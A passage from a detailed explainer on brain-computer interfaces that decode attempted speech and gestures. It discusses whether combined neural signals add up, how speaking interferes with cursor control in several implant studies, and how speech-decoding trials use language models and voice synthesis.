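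Engineers can prevent this false activation by including speech in the training data, labelled as "no gesture". They can also choose a better formula for the decoder, such as a single score of 4 × A − B. Saying "hello" raises A by 1 and B by 4, so the two changes cancel and the score stays at 3, the same as when the person does nothing. A thumbs-up scores 14 and a wave scores 22.

Under the additive model, this decoder also works when a person attempts speech and a gesture at the same time. Saying "hello" while waving would give a reading of (7, 6), the sum of a baseline of (1, 1), a speech part of (1, 4) and a gesture part of (5, 1). The score is 28 − 6 = 22, the same as for a wave alone.

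Now suppose there is an interaction of −3 at electrode A and −1 at electrode B. The reading becomes (4, 5), and the score falls to 16 − 5 = 11. The closest score in the decoder's training is 14, so the avatar gives a thumbs-up instead of a wave. The decoder's formula cancels out speech perfectly, but it doesn't account for the interaction because isolated attempts contain no information about it.

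Training on concurrent attempts would correct the error, because the decoder would learn that a score of about 11 during speech means a wave. But training can't restore information that the interaction has removed. Suppose saying "hello" with a thumbs-up gives a reading of (3, 6), which scores 6. The scores during speech would be 3 for no gesture, 6 for a thumbs-up and 11 for a wave, compared with 3, 14 and 22 without speech. These scores are closer together, so the same amount of noise causes more errors, at least with this formula. With 253 electrodes, a decoder has many more ways to tell the options apart, but a strong interaction could still make concurrent attempts harder to decode than isolated ones.

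### What the 2026 recordings showed

The UCSF team found that attempting speech and gestures together produced some of the same brain activity as attempting each alone, but the overall pattern was very different. According to NIH, scientists had suspected that the activity would be a simple combination of the two signals.

NIH describes simultaneous communication as "more than the sum of its parts" but gives neither the direction nor the size of the difference. The brain could have been less active than the sum predicts, because a negative interaction also departs from the sum. Concurrent activity can also differ from both speech alone and gesture alone and still fit the additive model. In the example, the model predicts (7, 6), which differs from the readings for "hello" alone and a wave alone. Testing the model requires comparing the concurrent recording with the predicted sum.

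NIH reports that the team's decoders were better at decoding concurrent attempts when trained on concurrent attempts than when trained on isolated ones. 央广网's description of the training data that reduced errors is less specific, and could refer to concurrent attempts, a pool of isolated speech and isolated gestures, or a mixture of all three.

A decoder trained only on concurrent attempts could learn to add a gesture to every phrase. The avatar also had to handle isolated attempts, so a mixture of isolated and concurrent data seems more sensible for training a real-time system, even if concurrent data alone were best for decoding concurrent attempts.

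The errors that 央广网 mentions may include false activations. The article explains that separately trained speech and gesture decoders can interfere with each other when they run in parallel, as when "hello" produces a thumbs-up in the example. However, it doesn't divide the errors into false activations, missed attempts and wrong choices, and neither account gives the size of the improvement. The size matters because a gain of only two percentage points would hardly justify the extra practice for a user who tires easily.

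Better decoding after concurrent training doesn't prove there is an interaction. A neural network can decode a pure sum incorrectly if it wasn't trained on any, just as the nearest-average decoder in the example would have trouble with unfamiliar readings. To separate the two explanations, researchers could make artificial concurrent data by adding isolated speech and gesture recordings and subtracting the baseline. If a decoder trained on these sums did as well as one trained on real concurrent attempts, it would only have needed examples of overlapping signals. If real concurrent data worked better, they must contain something the sums lack. The training sets would also have to be the same size, because more data of any type usually improves a decoder.

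The same experiment would show how much practice a user needs. If the interaction is similar for all pairs of phrases and gestures, for example if speech always weakens the gesture signal, a decoder could learn it from a few combinations and apply it to the rest. If each phrase changes each gesture differently, the user would have to practise far more combinations.

### Several fingers and both hands

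For comparison, researchers have examined in more detail whether the brain activity for moving two fingers is the sum of the activity for moving each one. Shah, Avansino and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-linear summation explains neural geometry of multi-finger movements in human premotor cortex*, recorded with microelectrodes from two men with tetraplegia as they attempted to move one or more fingers.

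As the additive model predicts, activity for several fingers largely followed the sum of the activity for single fingers, with two exceptions. First, normalisation kept the overall response from growing in proportion to the number of fingers moving. Second, the pattern for a weakly represented finger changed significantly when a strongly represented finger moved at the same time. Shah and colleagues report that decoders that could allow for such effects did better than purely linear ones.

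When normalisation shrinks every electrode's response by the same proportion, the pattern keeps its shape, so a decoder can compare shapes and ignore overall size. A change in the pattern itself is harder to correct because the decoder has to learn a different pattern for the same movement. If the same rule applies across body parts, speech should be more vulnerable at electrodes near the hand area, where Stavisky and colleagues found its signal much weaker than that of arm movement, and gestures should be more vulnerable near the mouth area. The 2026 team's recordings could test this prediction, although a surface array may miss changes that microelectrodes detect.

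*Representational geometry of multi-digit coordination in the macaque grasping network* (Sheng, Agudelo-Toro and colleagues, 2026) reports larger departures from the sum in a monkey. The researchers recorded from 192 channels in three areas that control grasping while the animal pressed switches with single fingers or pairs. Activity for pairs generally could not be reduced to a simple combination of the single-finger patterns. In the primary motor cortex, the pattern for pressing with the index and middle fingers together correlated positively with the pattern for the middle finger alone (0.44) but negatively with the pattern for the index finger alone (−0.26). A plain sum of the two single-finger patterns would normally resemble both.

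This is weak evidence about people, especially about speech. It comes from one monkey, which succeeded on only 47.5% of trials, and the researchers had no measurements of muscle activity or finger force. The monkey may have moved its index finger differently when it had to press with both fingers. Sheng and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which decoders trained on single fingers did work on combinations.

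The two sets of results are easier to reconcile if additivity is a matter of degree. Activity can be close enough to the sum for a decoder to predict new combinations well, but differ from it enough that extra training helps. The degree may also depend on where the electrodes are. The monkey's three brain areas differed in how closely activity for finger pairs resembled activity for single fingers, so Sheng and colleagues suggested that the value of single-finger training may depend on which area a decoder uses. A UCSF array covers a long strip of cortex, so activity may fit the additive model much better at some electrodes than at others.

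Moving both hands at once raises the same problem on a larger scale. Deo, Willett and colleagues (2024), in *Brain control of bimanual movement enabled by recurrent neural networks*, enabled a person with paralysis to move two computer cursors at once by attempting movements with both hands. The brain activity for each hand changes when both move, so the combined activity is not a simple sum. The researchers used neural networks because they can learn such changes. They also had to stretch, compress and reorder the training recordings in time, because networks that had learned the regular rhythm of the training trials did not transfer well to real-time control. A speech and gesture decoder could have the same weakness. If every training trial starts a phrase and a wave on the same cue, the network may come to depend on that timing and work less well when a user nods halfway through a sentence.

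All these studies draw on a small number of people. T5, for example, took part in the 2019 speech recordings and in *A high-performance brain–computer interface for finger decoding and quadcopter game control*, in which he controlled the thumb and two pairs of fingers on a virtual hand. When studies share a participant, their findings may agree partly because of features of that person's brain.

### What could cause the interaction

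Even if the 2026 team found a true interaction, with no contribution from units or rescaling, the recordings would not show why concurrent activity differs from the sum. Several causes are possible, and they have different consequences for a working device.

One possible explanation for the interaction is planning. A person who speaks and waves together has to coordinate the two, which may require activity that neither action needs alone. This activity could plausibly occur in the inter-effector regions. Sadiq and Waugh (2026), in *Spatial and Functional Organization of the Somato-Cognitive Action Network*, found with fMRI that these regions in healthy adults were 3.4 times as active during the cue as during the movement. The monkey in the finger study also took longer to start combined movements, about 0.2 seconds compared with 0.1 or less for single fingers. But none of these experiments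 combined speech with a gesture, and fMRI is too slow to follow the fraction of a second in which a person prepares to wave. Electrodes are fast enough, so if participants knew what to attempt a second or two before the signal to begin, researchers could check whether the interaction appeared during the wait.

Changed effort would be harder to rule out. People may put less effort into a wave when they are also trying to speak, and someone with severe paralysis may make no visible movement that would reveal this. If the user in the two-electrode example makes only 60% of the usual effort to wave, and the brain activity falls in proportion, the gesture part drops from (5, 1) to (3, 0.6). A researcher who assumed full effort would calculate an interaction of −2 at electrode A and −0.4 at electrode B, even though the speech and gesture activity still added exactly.

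Attention could have the same effect. A participant who concentrates on the phrase may begin the gesture late or leave it unfinished, and averaging many such attempts would produce a weaker and more spread-out response. Attention might also help explain why concurrent tasks can impair speech decoding. Researchers could test the effort explanation by asking participants to attempt a wave alone at half strength. If the activity resembled the gesture part of a concurrent attempt, reduced effort would be enough to explain the weaker response. They could test attention by pairing speech with a task that needs concentration but no movement, such as watching for a colour change.

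The cause of the interaction affects how long a decoder's training stays useful. An interaction that comes from the wiring of the cortex should be fairly stable, but one that comes from divided attention or reduced effort may shrink as the user gets better at doing both at once. A decoder trained on the user's first attempts would then become less accurate as the user improved, until engineers retrained it.

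Watching an avatar could also affect brain recordings during real-time tests, because the motor cortex responds when people watch someone else act. Brown University's *Brain-computer interface study sheds light on neural activity during observation* (2026) describes recordings of individual neurons in people watching different kinds of hands perform actions. The neurons responded most strongly to realistic hands and less strongly to robotic or abstract ones. A lifelike avatar that waves could therefore cause some wave-related activity in the user watching it. That activity would be absent from training recordings made without the avatar, and it could make the decoder repeat a gesture after the user had stopped attempting it. Researchers could measure this effect by playing the avatar's gestures while the participant rests.

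## Experiments on doing two things at once with a brain implant

Overlap between speech and gesture signals would matter little if people could still control a device well while doing something else. Researchers have tested this mainly with computer cursors, whose speed and path show small losses of control. One man, using electrodes in the speech area, took about a second longer to reach a target while speaking. In a man with electrodes in the hand area, saying a single word caused no measurable loss of control.

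### A cursor controlled from the speech area

Singer-Clark, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Speech motor cortex enables BCI cursor control and click*, worked with T15, a 45-year-old man with ALS who had tetraplegia and severely impaired speech. His implant had four microelectrode arrays, with 256 electrodes in total, in the part of the left motor cortex most associated with speech. He is the UC Davis participant mentioned earlier, who already communicated through a speech decoder and could also move a cursor with the same implant.

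T15 reached his first target under his own control 40 seconds into his first attempt, and in later sessions he selected the correct target in 93% of 1,263 trials.

The decoder updated the cursor's velocity every 10 milliseconds. With the settings from the speaking test, the rule was:

new velocity = 0.9 × previous velocity + 0.1 × gain × (weights × brain activity)

The gain sets the overall speed, and the weights determine how much activity at each electrode pushes the cursor in each direction. The researchers calculated the weights from recordings of T15 trying to move the cursor to known targets. The decoder keeps 90% of the previous velocity to smooth the path, so a single noisy reading has little effect, and less than half of that effect remains after 70 milliseconds. This smoothing does not block longer disturbances. If speaking pushed the cursor steadily to the left for 0.2 seconds,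 the push would reach 88% of its full strength. The training recordings contained no speech, so the decoder could not learn to ignore the effect of speaking.

In each trial of the speaking test, T15 saw a target and a word, which the computer also read aloud. About 1.5 seconds later the word disappeared and the target turned green, which signaled him to move the cursor to the target and keep it there for 1.5 seconds. In some trials he heard a beep at an unpredictable moment and had to say the word while still controlling the cursor. In separate control blocks he heard the same beeps but stayed silent.

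| Block | Beep | What T15 had to do | Median time to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking | Yes | Move the cursor and say the word | 4.51 s |
| Speaking | No | Move the cursor, ready to speak | 3.51 s |
| Control | Yes | Move the cursor and ignore the beep | 3.49 s |
| Control | No | Move the cursor | 3.37 s |

The two control conditions differ only in the beep, which added 0.12 seconds. This difference was not statistically significant, so a sudden sound was not much of a distraction. Keeping a word ready without having to say it added a similarly small 0.14 seconds. Speaking slowed T15 more. In the conditions with a beep, he took 1.02 seconds longer (29%) when he answered it than when he did not. If these times include the final 1.5-second hold, the rest of the trial took about 50% longer.

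Singer-Clark and colleagues conclude that producing speech interfered with the cursor and that hearing sounds did not. The control blocks support the second conclusion for the beep, but not for the sound of T15's own voice, which he heard only when he spoke. Answering the beep also required him to recall the word and start a second action, so the extra second may not come entirely from moving his mouth. All these data come from one session with one person.

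The researchers then replayed the recordings without the electrodes that responded to speech. Decoding did not recover, which suggests that those electrodes were not the whole problem. Weak speech signals at the remaining electrodes may have added up to a substantial disturbance. The cursor signal may also have changed while T15 was speaking.

### Three causes of interference

A second task can disrupt a BCI when its signals overlap with those of the first, as in the earlier example where saying "hello" produced an unwanted thumbs-up. Training on both tasks together should help, and Singer-Clark and colleagues propose this for T15's cursor.

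With divided attention, by contrast, someone thinking about what to say may take longer to notice that the cursor is off course, or may correct it less carefully. A demanding mental task should then worsen cursor control even if the person barely speaks, and retraining the decoder would not give the user more attention.

The user may also attempt a different movement while speaking. People often move their heads when they talk, and they may pause a hand movement to begin a word. The cursor could then go to the wrong place even if the decoder reads the brain signals correctly.

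T15's results are hard to attribute to one cause. Before the study he used a head-controlled mouse, and in early sessions his head visibly followed the cursor. Suppressing the movement was uncomfortable, but he could later control the cursor with his head mostly still. If the decoder had learned to use activity related to head movement, a change in how he held his head while speaking could have slowed him down. He also often described his method as "intuition", even when the researchers had asked him to imagine using a mouse with his right hand. They could not be sure what he was attempting when he was silent, or whether it changed when he spoke.

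### Speaking while the hand area controls the cursor

Stavisky, Willett and colleagues had already run a similar experiment with tighter control over head movement, reported in *Speech-related dorsal motor cortex activity does not interfere with iBCI cursor control* (2020). The participant was T5, whose hand-area electrodes had also provided some of the 2019 speech recordings. A camera tracked his headband, and a trial failed immediately if he moved his head too fast.

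T5 heard a pair of clicks every 4 to 10 seconds while he moved a cursor between targets. In some five-minute blocks he answered each pair with the same short word, and in others he said nothing. His median time to target was 1.66 seconds in trials unaffected by clicks, 1.93 seconds when he answered the clicks, and 2.06 seconds when he heard them but stayed silent. The difference between speaking and staying silent was not significant.

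Without the silent blocks, the researchers would have seen a 16% slowdown when T5 spoke and could easily have attributed it to speech. The clicks themselves seem to have distracted him, and Stavisky and colleagues suggest that resisting the urge to answer may also have taken some effort. Speaking had one small effect, which was that the decoded direction was briefly less accurate about 0.9 seconds after the clicks than when he stayed silent.

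The recordings help explain why T5 lost so little control. When he spoke without using the cursor, firing rates in the hand area changed by an average of 6.40 spikes per second. When he spoke while controlling the cursor, they changed by only 1.85, or 71% less. In the additive model, this is a strong negative interaction.

Stavisky and colleagues also calculated how strongly this activity would push the cursor:

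- moving to a target produced an average push of 450 pixels per second;
- speaking during cursor control produced 36, or 8% of that;
- speaking alone would have produced 137, or 30%, if the decoder had been running.

Speech was therefore more likely to move the cursor when T5 was not trying to move it. If the same is true of surface recordings, a combined speech and gesture system is more likely to detect false gestures when the user only speaks than when the user speaks and gestures together. Stavisky and colleagues warn that a robotic arm left switched on might move when its user talks. They suggest using a separate decoder to detect whether the user is trying to move at all, as the rest class does in the avatar system.

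The reason for the reduction is unknown. The brain may suppress activity for other body parts whenever a person tries to move the arm on the opposite side from the electrodes. Or T5 may have learned to suppress speech signals over many months of BCI practice, in which case a new user might not have the same protection. Stavisky and colleagues propose testing this in a beginner who attempts arm movements without seeing a cursor respond.

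T5 also did one block while telling a story he improvised. His median time to target was 3.35 seconds, compared with 2.73 in the preceding silent block, an increase of 23%. He said he sometimes had to stop thinking about the story to reach a target. This suggests that divided attention slowed him down, but continuous speech may also produce stronger or more disruptive signals than single words. Repeating a well-rehearsed passage would help separate the two explanations, because it requires continuous speech but little invention.

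### The source for NIH's statement about speech

NIH's news release states that attempting speech and non-verbal communication together "seemingly diminishes speech capabilities". It links to the 2020 study of T5, which does not show this. T5 spoke aloud, and the researchers measured how well he controlled the cursor. They did not run a speech decoder during the task or test whether his speech became slower or less clear.

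The study does support the narrower claim that speech signals in the hand area become much weaker when a person also attempts to move the arm. Stavisky and colleagues infer that a speech decoder relying on that area would lose most of its information, and they recommend also recording from the speech area. The UCSF array covers both areas, so this warning applies less to the 2026 system.

Singer-Clark and colleagues also scored only the cursor, so neither experiment shows how much a simultaneous movement affects speech decoding. The 2026 study could show this by comparing the decoder's accuracy on the same phrases with and without a gesture, but the coverage does not include that comparison.

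### Memory tasks and scalp recordings

In *Motor cortex-based intracortical BCI performance is robust to changes in attentional load*, Canario, Shearer and colleagues (2026) combined cursor control with a memory test to study attention with little speech involved. Two men with tetraplegia, P2 and P4, had microelectrodes in the motor cortex as part of a trial to restore arm and hand function. They moved a cursor to a target, clicked to grab it, dragged it back to the centre and released it. Meanwhile, they heard a letter every 2.5 seconds. In the easier version, they said "match" if it was the same as the previous letter. In the harder version, they said "match" if it was the same as the letter heard two letters earlier.

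Neither participant's success rate changed significantly. P2 took slightly longer and followed a less direct path in the easier version than in the harder one, the opposite of what we would expect if greater mental load impaired his control. Both men's accuracy on the memory task was at least 89% during cursor control, so they had not ignored the letters. They also rated the combined tasks as more demanding than cursor control alone, and scalp recordings showed changes in brain rhythms associated with attention.

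P2 received his implant about eight years before the experiment, and on average only 68 of his 176 motor channels had firing rates above 2 spikes per second. P4, about six months after surgery, had 186 such channels out of 192. Canario and colleagues suggest that P2's weaker signal made him more vulnerable to a second task, and they put his average drop in success rate at less than 10%. With only two participants, the lack of a significant difference does not rule out a modest loss.

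The result makes it less likely that attention alone explains T15's extra second, but remembering letters is much easier than holding a conversation, which requires listening, deciding what to say and choosing the words. T5's slower performance during the story may better show how that kind of effort affects performance, although it comes from a single block.

Earlier work used electroencephalography (EEG), which records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. In *Speaking and cognitive distractions during EEG-based brain control of a virtual neuroprosthesis-arm* (Foldes and Taylor, 2013), six able-bodied people controlled a simulated arm through EEG by physically moving or resting their right hand and feet. They heard a letter every two seconds and ignored it, repeated it or said the previous letter. Average performance declined as the letter task became harder. The share of targets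 reached fell by 11% and the efficiency of the arm's path by 8.6%. Movements took 7.2% longer, but that change was not statistically significant.

The experiment cannot separate the effect of speaking from the effect of concentration, because no condition had participants do a memory task in silence. The participants may also have moved their hands and feet differently while talking. Jaw muscles could also contaminate the EEG, because their electrical signals are strong enough to reach electrodes across the scalp. The decoder treated higher signal power as a sign of resting limbs and moved the simulated arm to the left and away from the body. Jaw activity should therefore have pulled the arm in that direction, but Foldes and Taylor found no such drift.

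Canario and colleagues cite other EEG studies with losses of 5% to 20% during additional tasks. EEG signals are much less detailed than microelectrode recordings, which probably explains part of the gap. The 2026 implant uses an ECoG array, which records more detail than EEG but less than microelectrodes, so the good results with microelectrodes may not fully apply to it.

### Whether electrode position explains the difference

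The obvious explanation for the different results in T15 and T5 is where their electrodes were, but the experiments differed in several other ways:

| | T15 | T5 |
|---|---|---|
| Electrode position | Speech area | Hand area |
| Condition | ALS | Spinal-cord injury |
| Ability to speak | Severely impaired | Able to speak |
| Word to say | Shown in each trial | Fixed for the whole block |
| Speech in decoder training | None | Some, in the second session |
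| Limit on head movement | None described | Enforced by camera |
| Added time from speaking a word | 1.02 s | None detected |

Decoder training could matter a great deal. During T5's second session, the researchers updated his decoder using one block in which he spoke and one in which he was silent. They did this to keep the comparison fair, but it also gave the decoder examples of cursor control during speech, which T15's decoder did not have. Those examples cannot account for all of T5's results, because his initial decoders were also trained without speech prompts.

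The effort of speaking may matter too. In the *Peer Review File* (2026) for a later paper on T15, his research team write that speaking aloud takes him more effort than silently mouthing words. They suspect that the extra effort makes him move his mouth more strongly and produces clearer brain signals. If he spoke aloud in the cursor test, those signals could have caused more interference than T5's easy speech.

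Singer-Clark and colleagues compared cursor decoders that used individual arrays in T15's brain with one that used all four. They measured each decoder's error as the angle between its predicted direction and the direction of the target. Guessing would give an average error of 90 degrees. The upper of the two arrays in an area called 6v had an error of 40 degrees, almost as good as the 39 degrees from all four arrays. The two arrays that were best for speech had errors of 75 and 88 degrees. Speech and cursor information were therefore concentrated in different places, but this small separation within the speech area was not enough to prevent interference, since using only the best cursor array did not restore control while he spoke.

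Electrode position probably explains part of the disagreement, since the weakening of speech signals in T5's hand area could plausibly protect gesture decoding. But comparing two people who differ in so many ways cannot settle the question. A stronger test would use electrodes in both areas of the same person, which the UCSF arrays make possible. Researchers could train one gesture decoder on the electrodes near the hand area and another on those near the mouth, then compare how much accuracy each loses when the participant also speaks. Using the same attempts for both decoders would keep attention, effort and head movement the same.

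### Whether the 2026 system was the first to do both

NIH calls the 2026 system the first to enable speech and upper-body gestures at once. 央广网 says more cautiously that earlier research mostly addressed speech or movement separately. Whether NIH's claim is correct depends on what counts as doing both.

People had spoken while using a BCI before, including Foldes and Taylor's participants in 2013 and T5 in 2020. But they used their own voices, and the computer decoded only movement.

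T15 is a closer precedent because the same implant gave him both decoded speech and a cursor. UC Davis' *Engineers, Neurosurgeons Help Restore Autonomy for People with Paralysis* describes cursor control from a speech BCI as a "world first" and quotes Singer-Clark naming gesture decoding as a possible future step. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) report in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* that T15 went on to use both speech and cursor in daily life. In the beep experiment, however, the researchers tested only the cursor while he spoke. Singer-Clark and colleagues suggest that users may prefer to alternate between speaking and moving the cursor for now, much as most people alternate between a keyboard and a mouse. Taking turns works well for using a computer, but a nod or a wave often has to accompany the words.

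In 2023, the UCSF group (Metzger and colleagues) had already decoded text, a synthetic voice and the movements of an animated face from the same woman's attempts to speak. Her avatar could also make facial gestures unrelated to speech, so neither multiple outputs nor expressive avatar movement was new in 2026. The new step was to decode an attempted phrase and a separate upper-body gesture while the user attempted both. None of these earlier experiments did that, so NIH's claim holds if "both modes" means decoded speech and decoded upper-body gestures.

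## Trials that decoded speech alone

Systems that decode speech without gestures handle far more words than the 2026 avatar system, which chose from 10 phrases. The most accurate one has a 125,000-word vocabulary and makes a few errors per hundred words. Others turn brain activity into a voice within about a second, and one of these lets its user change intonation.

### From 50 words to 125,000

In 2021 Chang's team decoded words from a 50-word vocabulary in a man with anarthria (loss of the ability to articulate speech) caused by a brainstem stroke. After 22 hours of recordings, the decoder identified 47.1% of single words correctly and had a word error rate of 25.6%, according to the review *The evolution of speech communication devices for anarthria*.

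In a trial published in 2022, Metzger and colleagues overcame the 50-word limit by having the same man spell words out. He could write any of 1,152 words without practising each one, but spelling was slower than decoding whole words because every letter took a separate attempt.

Two papers in *Nature* in August 2023 described systems that removed most of the need to train on each word by decoding phonemes, the individual sounds of speech. A decoder that recognises every phoneme can in principle handle any word, including words the user never attempted in training. One system was UCSF's, and the other came from Stanford, where T12, a woman with ALS, had microelectrodes in her brain's speech area. She reached 62 words per minute, with a word error rate of 9.1% for a 50-word vocabulary and 23.8% for a 125,000-word vocabulary.

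One wrong word in four is still too many for ordinary conversation. Researchers at UC Davis largely solved this problem for T15, the man with ALS from the cursor experiment. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* reported in 2024 that his system decoded 99.6% of words correctly on its first day, with a 50-word vocabulary and 30 minutes of training data. On the second day, after another 1.4 hours of training, accuracy was 90.2% with a 125,000-word vocabulary, and it later held at 97.5%. Prompted sentences are easier to score than conversation, but the 2026 review *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* gives an error rate of 3.7% for conversations that the researchers could label, compared with 2.5% for prompted sentences. In the later home study, Card and colleagues report more than 99% accuracy on prompted words.

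Comparing T15's 2.5% word error rate with the 25.5% of the woman in UCSF's 2023 trial can't show how much difference the microelectrodes made, because the trials differed in other ways. T15 could still make sounds and mouth words, and he had been ill for about five years when he received his implant. The woman had been unable to speak for 18 years and made her attempts silently. The teams also used different decoders and language models.

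### One array for text, a voice and a face

The 2023 UCSF trial is the closest predecessor of the 2026 avatar, because Metzger and colleagues used a single ECoG array to produce text, sound and facial movement. The system produced text at a median of 78 words per minute. They timed each attempt from the signal to begin until the decoder detected that the participant had stopped, and she paused for 0.3 to 0.5 seconds between words to help the decoder find the boundaries.

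The synthetic voice was harder to train than the text decoder. A voice decoder needs examples of the sound it should produce, and the woman could not speak the training sentences. The researchers used recordings of another speaker and computer-generated speech instead. The system then worked in three steps:

1. A separate program converted the example recordings into sequences of 100 kinds of short sound unit.
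2. A neural network learned to predict those units from the woman's brain activity.
3. A speech synthesiser turned the predicted units into audio, which she heard after a brief delay.

Afterwards, the team also converted the audio into a voice resembling her own, using a short recording from before her stroke.

Volunteers listened to her synthetic speech and wrote down what they heard. Their median word error rate was 8.2% for a set of 50 phrases, 28.2% for 529 phrases and 54.4% for sentences from the 1,024-word vocabulary. Her text decoder had a word error rate of 25.5% on that same vocabulary.

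The researchers tried two methods of animating the face. In real time, the system sent the decoded audio to commercial animation software made for games and films, which generates mouth movements to match a sound. This kept the lips in sync with the voice, but the face could move only when there was speech.

The second method skipped the audio and decoded movements of the jaw, lips and tongue directly from brain activity. For training data, the researchers ran the example recordings through the animation software and saved the movements it produced. They compressed these movements into a limited set of codes, trained a neural network to predict the codes from the woman's brain activity, and converted the predictions back into smooth motion. They tested this method only offline.

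Volunteers watched silent clips of the directly decoded face and picked which of two sentences it was saying. They were right 85.7% of the time for the 50 phrases and 74.3% for the 1,024-word set, compared with 50% for guessing on either set. The face also moved somewhat like a real one. Across the larger set, its jaw opening correlated at 0.73 with that of eight healthy speakers, but its mouth width at only 0.45.

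Expressions unrelated to speech needed another decoder. The woman tried to look happy, sad or surprised, each at low, medium and high intensity. Offline, a classifier correctly identified which of the nine combinations she was attempting 74.0% of the time, and 96.9% when it considered only the three strong expressions. It also identified six mouth movements, such as puckering the lips, with 87.8% accuracy. She also used these movements and the strong expressions to control the avatar in real time, but only in an unscored demonstration. This part of the trial most closely resembles the 2026 gesture system, because the decoder selected an item from a list and the software animated it.

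In a small test within the same trial, the woman attempted either a code word or one of four finger movements, and the classifier distinguished speech from finger movement in 569 of 570 attempts. The speech and finger patterns were largely independent. These results are encouraging for a combined system, but she never attempted both at once.

### How a language model turns sounds into sentences

A phoneme decoder's probabilities often fit several sentences almost equally well, and the language model helps choose between them. The 2023 UCSF system used a 5-gram model, a simple language model that estimates how likely each word is based on up to four preceding words. The team trained it on 18,284 sentences from tweets and film scripts.

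For each candidate sentence, the program calculated a score:

score = log P(sounds given the brain activity) + 4.5 × log P(words) − 0.26 × number of words

P stands for probability. The 4.5 sets the weight of the language model, and the last term slightly penalises candidates with more words. Scoring every possible sentence would take far too long, so the program used a beam search, which builds candidates one sound at a time. At each step it keeps only the best ones and drops any sequence that can't form a word in the vocabulary.

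Suppose a user tries to say "I have a cold", and the decoder has trouble with the first sound of the last word. It gives "gold" a probability of 60% and "cold" 40%. The language model gives "cold" a probability of 2% after "I have a", and "gold" 0.1%. If both sources have equal weight, multiplying the probabilities gives 0.008 for "cold" and 0.0006 for "gold". "Cold" is chosen because its score is about 13 times higher, even though "gold" was more likely based on the brain recording alone.

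The same calculation would produce an error if the user meant "gold". Language models give common words higher probabilities, so a decoder needs stronger evidence from the brain to choose an unusual word or name. Huang, Patel and colleagues (2025) found in *Word-Level Error Analysis in Decoding Systems* that the errors of brain-to-text systems differ between frequent and rare words, which an overall word error rate doesn't show.

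Most of the accuracy still comes from the brain signal. In the UCSF trial, the neural network alone got 29.4% of speech sounds wrong in an offline test, and the full system got 18.5% wrong. *Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese using brain-computer interface*, a November 2025 study of Mandarin, reports a similar gain, from 61.5% of characters right with brain signals alone to 73.1% with a language model, while output slowed from 56.7 to 49.7 characters per minute. That test used a microphone to detect when the participant started speaking, so the method would not work in the same form for someone who can't make a sound.

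A language model gives almost no help to a decoder that picks one of 10 phrases. The model corrects a doubtful word by using the words around it, but a whole phrase chosen in one step has no surrounding words. If the decoder confuses two phrases, both are good English, so grammar can't be used to tell which one is correct.

Designers could add a substitute based on the conversation. After someone asks "How are you?", the system could give "I'm fine" a higher starting probability than "goodbye". Designers could also use the phrase to predict the gesture, but strong predictions of either kind would work worst when the user wanted to do something unexpected.

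### Voices with less delay

In the 2023 system, the neural network processed each recording both forwards and backwards, so it could not decode the beginning of an attempt to speak until the attempt had ended. Marni Ellery, in a University of California news release, puts the delay at about eight seconds for a sentence. During that time, other people in a conversation may change the subject.

In 2025, Littlejohn, Cho and colleagues addressed this with the same woman in *A streaming brain-to-voice neuroprosthesis to restore naturalistic communication*. Samantha Brosler, who later led the avatar study, was on the team. They used a recurrent neural network transducer, a type of model that phone assistants use to transcribe speech as it arrives. Every 80 milliseconds, the model combines new brain activity with the sounds it has already produced, then either adds another sound or waits for more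 data, so it can decode speech without waiting for the sentence to end.

The first sound came a median of 1.12 seconds after the system detected an attempt, and the first text after 1.01 seconds. The woman reached 47.5 words per minute with the 1,024-word vocabulary and 90.9 with a set of 50 phrases. However, according to the 2026 review, the sentences in the 1,024-word test had also appeared in training, about seven times each on average. The 2023 text test used only sentences she had not attempted before, so it was a stricter test of whether the decoder could handle new ones.

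The team checked whether the model had merely memorised its training sentences. According to Neuroscience News' *Brain-to-Voice AI Streams Natural Speech for People with Paralysis*, it could synthesise words that were not in the training data. Offline, it could run continuously and detect when she was trying to speak, as a device must when nobody is there to give a starting signal. But ScienceAlert reports that the streamed voice was considerably less accurate than text decoding. She silently attempted to say the sentences, as in the earlier trial, although the ScienceAlert article says that she only had to think them.

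UC Davis reduced the delay much further. In *An instantaneous voice-synthesis neuroprosthesis* (2025), the decoder processed signals from T15's 256 microelectrodes every 10 milliseconds and converted them straight into sound, so he heard his synthetic voice as he tried to speak. It did not identify words, so it had no vocabulary limit. It also decoded other features of the voice, which let T15 change his intonation and sing short melodies. Sergey Stavisky, the senior author, told UC Davis that decoding text is like text messaging, while the new system is more like a voice call. Christian Herff, a neuroscientist at Maastricht University who was not involved, called it "the holy grail in speech BCIs" in Scientific American.

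The voice's measured intelligibility depended heavily on the test. When listeners matched each recording to one of six possible sentences, they were right 94.34% of the time. When they transcribed the recordings without any options, their word error rate was 43.75%. T15's text system had an error rate of 2.5%. Much of that difference is probably because the voice system plays words immediately, so it can't correct the first word when the rest of the sentence makes the meaning clear.

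Newer work has started to reduce that loss of accuracy. *Brain2Speech-Net* (2026) also produces speech without decoding text first. Its word error rate was 47% without a word list and about 20% with a 125,000-word language model. Listeners misheard about 5% of words from Brain2voice 2.0, a system described in a 2026 preprint that Yang, Duan and colleagues include in their survey, *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026). Both results come from offline tests. If they hold up in real time, a synthetic voice could become nearly as reliable as text.

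Some expression is also possible without a synthetic voice. In April 2026, *Encoding of speech modes and loudness in ventral precentral gyrus* described a test in which T15 tried to say some words in a sentence more loudly than others. One decoder identified the words and another the loudness. The screen showed a word in capitals if the loudness decoder detected loud speech for more than half the word's duration. This decoder detected 89% of the loud words and wrongly marked 2% of the normal ones, and the word error rate stayed at about 3%. Like the 2026 avatar system, the test used two decoders on the same brain activity. But loudness is part of speaking, so the test doesn't show that a separate hand gesture would leave word decoding equally unaffected.

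Most of these systems learn from one person's recordings, and collecting them takes time and effort that some patients can't spare. Spalding, Duraivel and colleagues (2026), in *Shared latent representations of speech production for cross-patient speech decoding*, looked for patterns of brain activity that different patients share, so that a decoder could learn from all of them. Duke University School of Medicine's *A new path for brain-to-speech tech* calls this the first demonstration in humans that pooling data across patients can work. Pooling could help a combined system even more than a speech decoder, because users of a combined system have to supply examples of speech, gestures and the two together.

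### Inner speech and unintended output

Attempting to speak can be tiring, and people who still have some breath and muscle control may make distracting sounds. Using inner speech, or imagined speech, would avoid both problems. But a decoder that decodes inner speech might also output words the user wanted to keep private.

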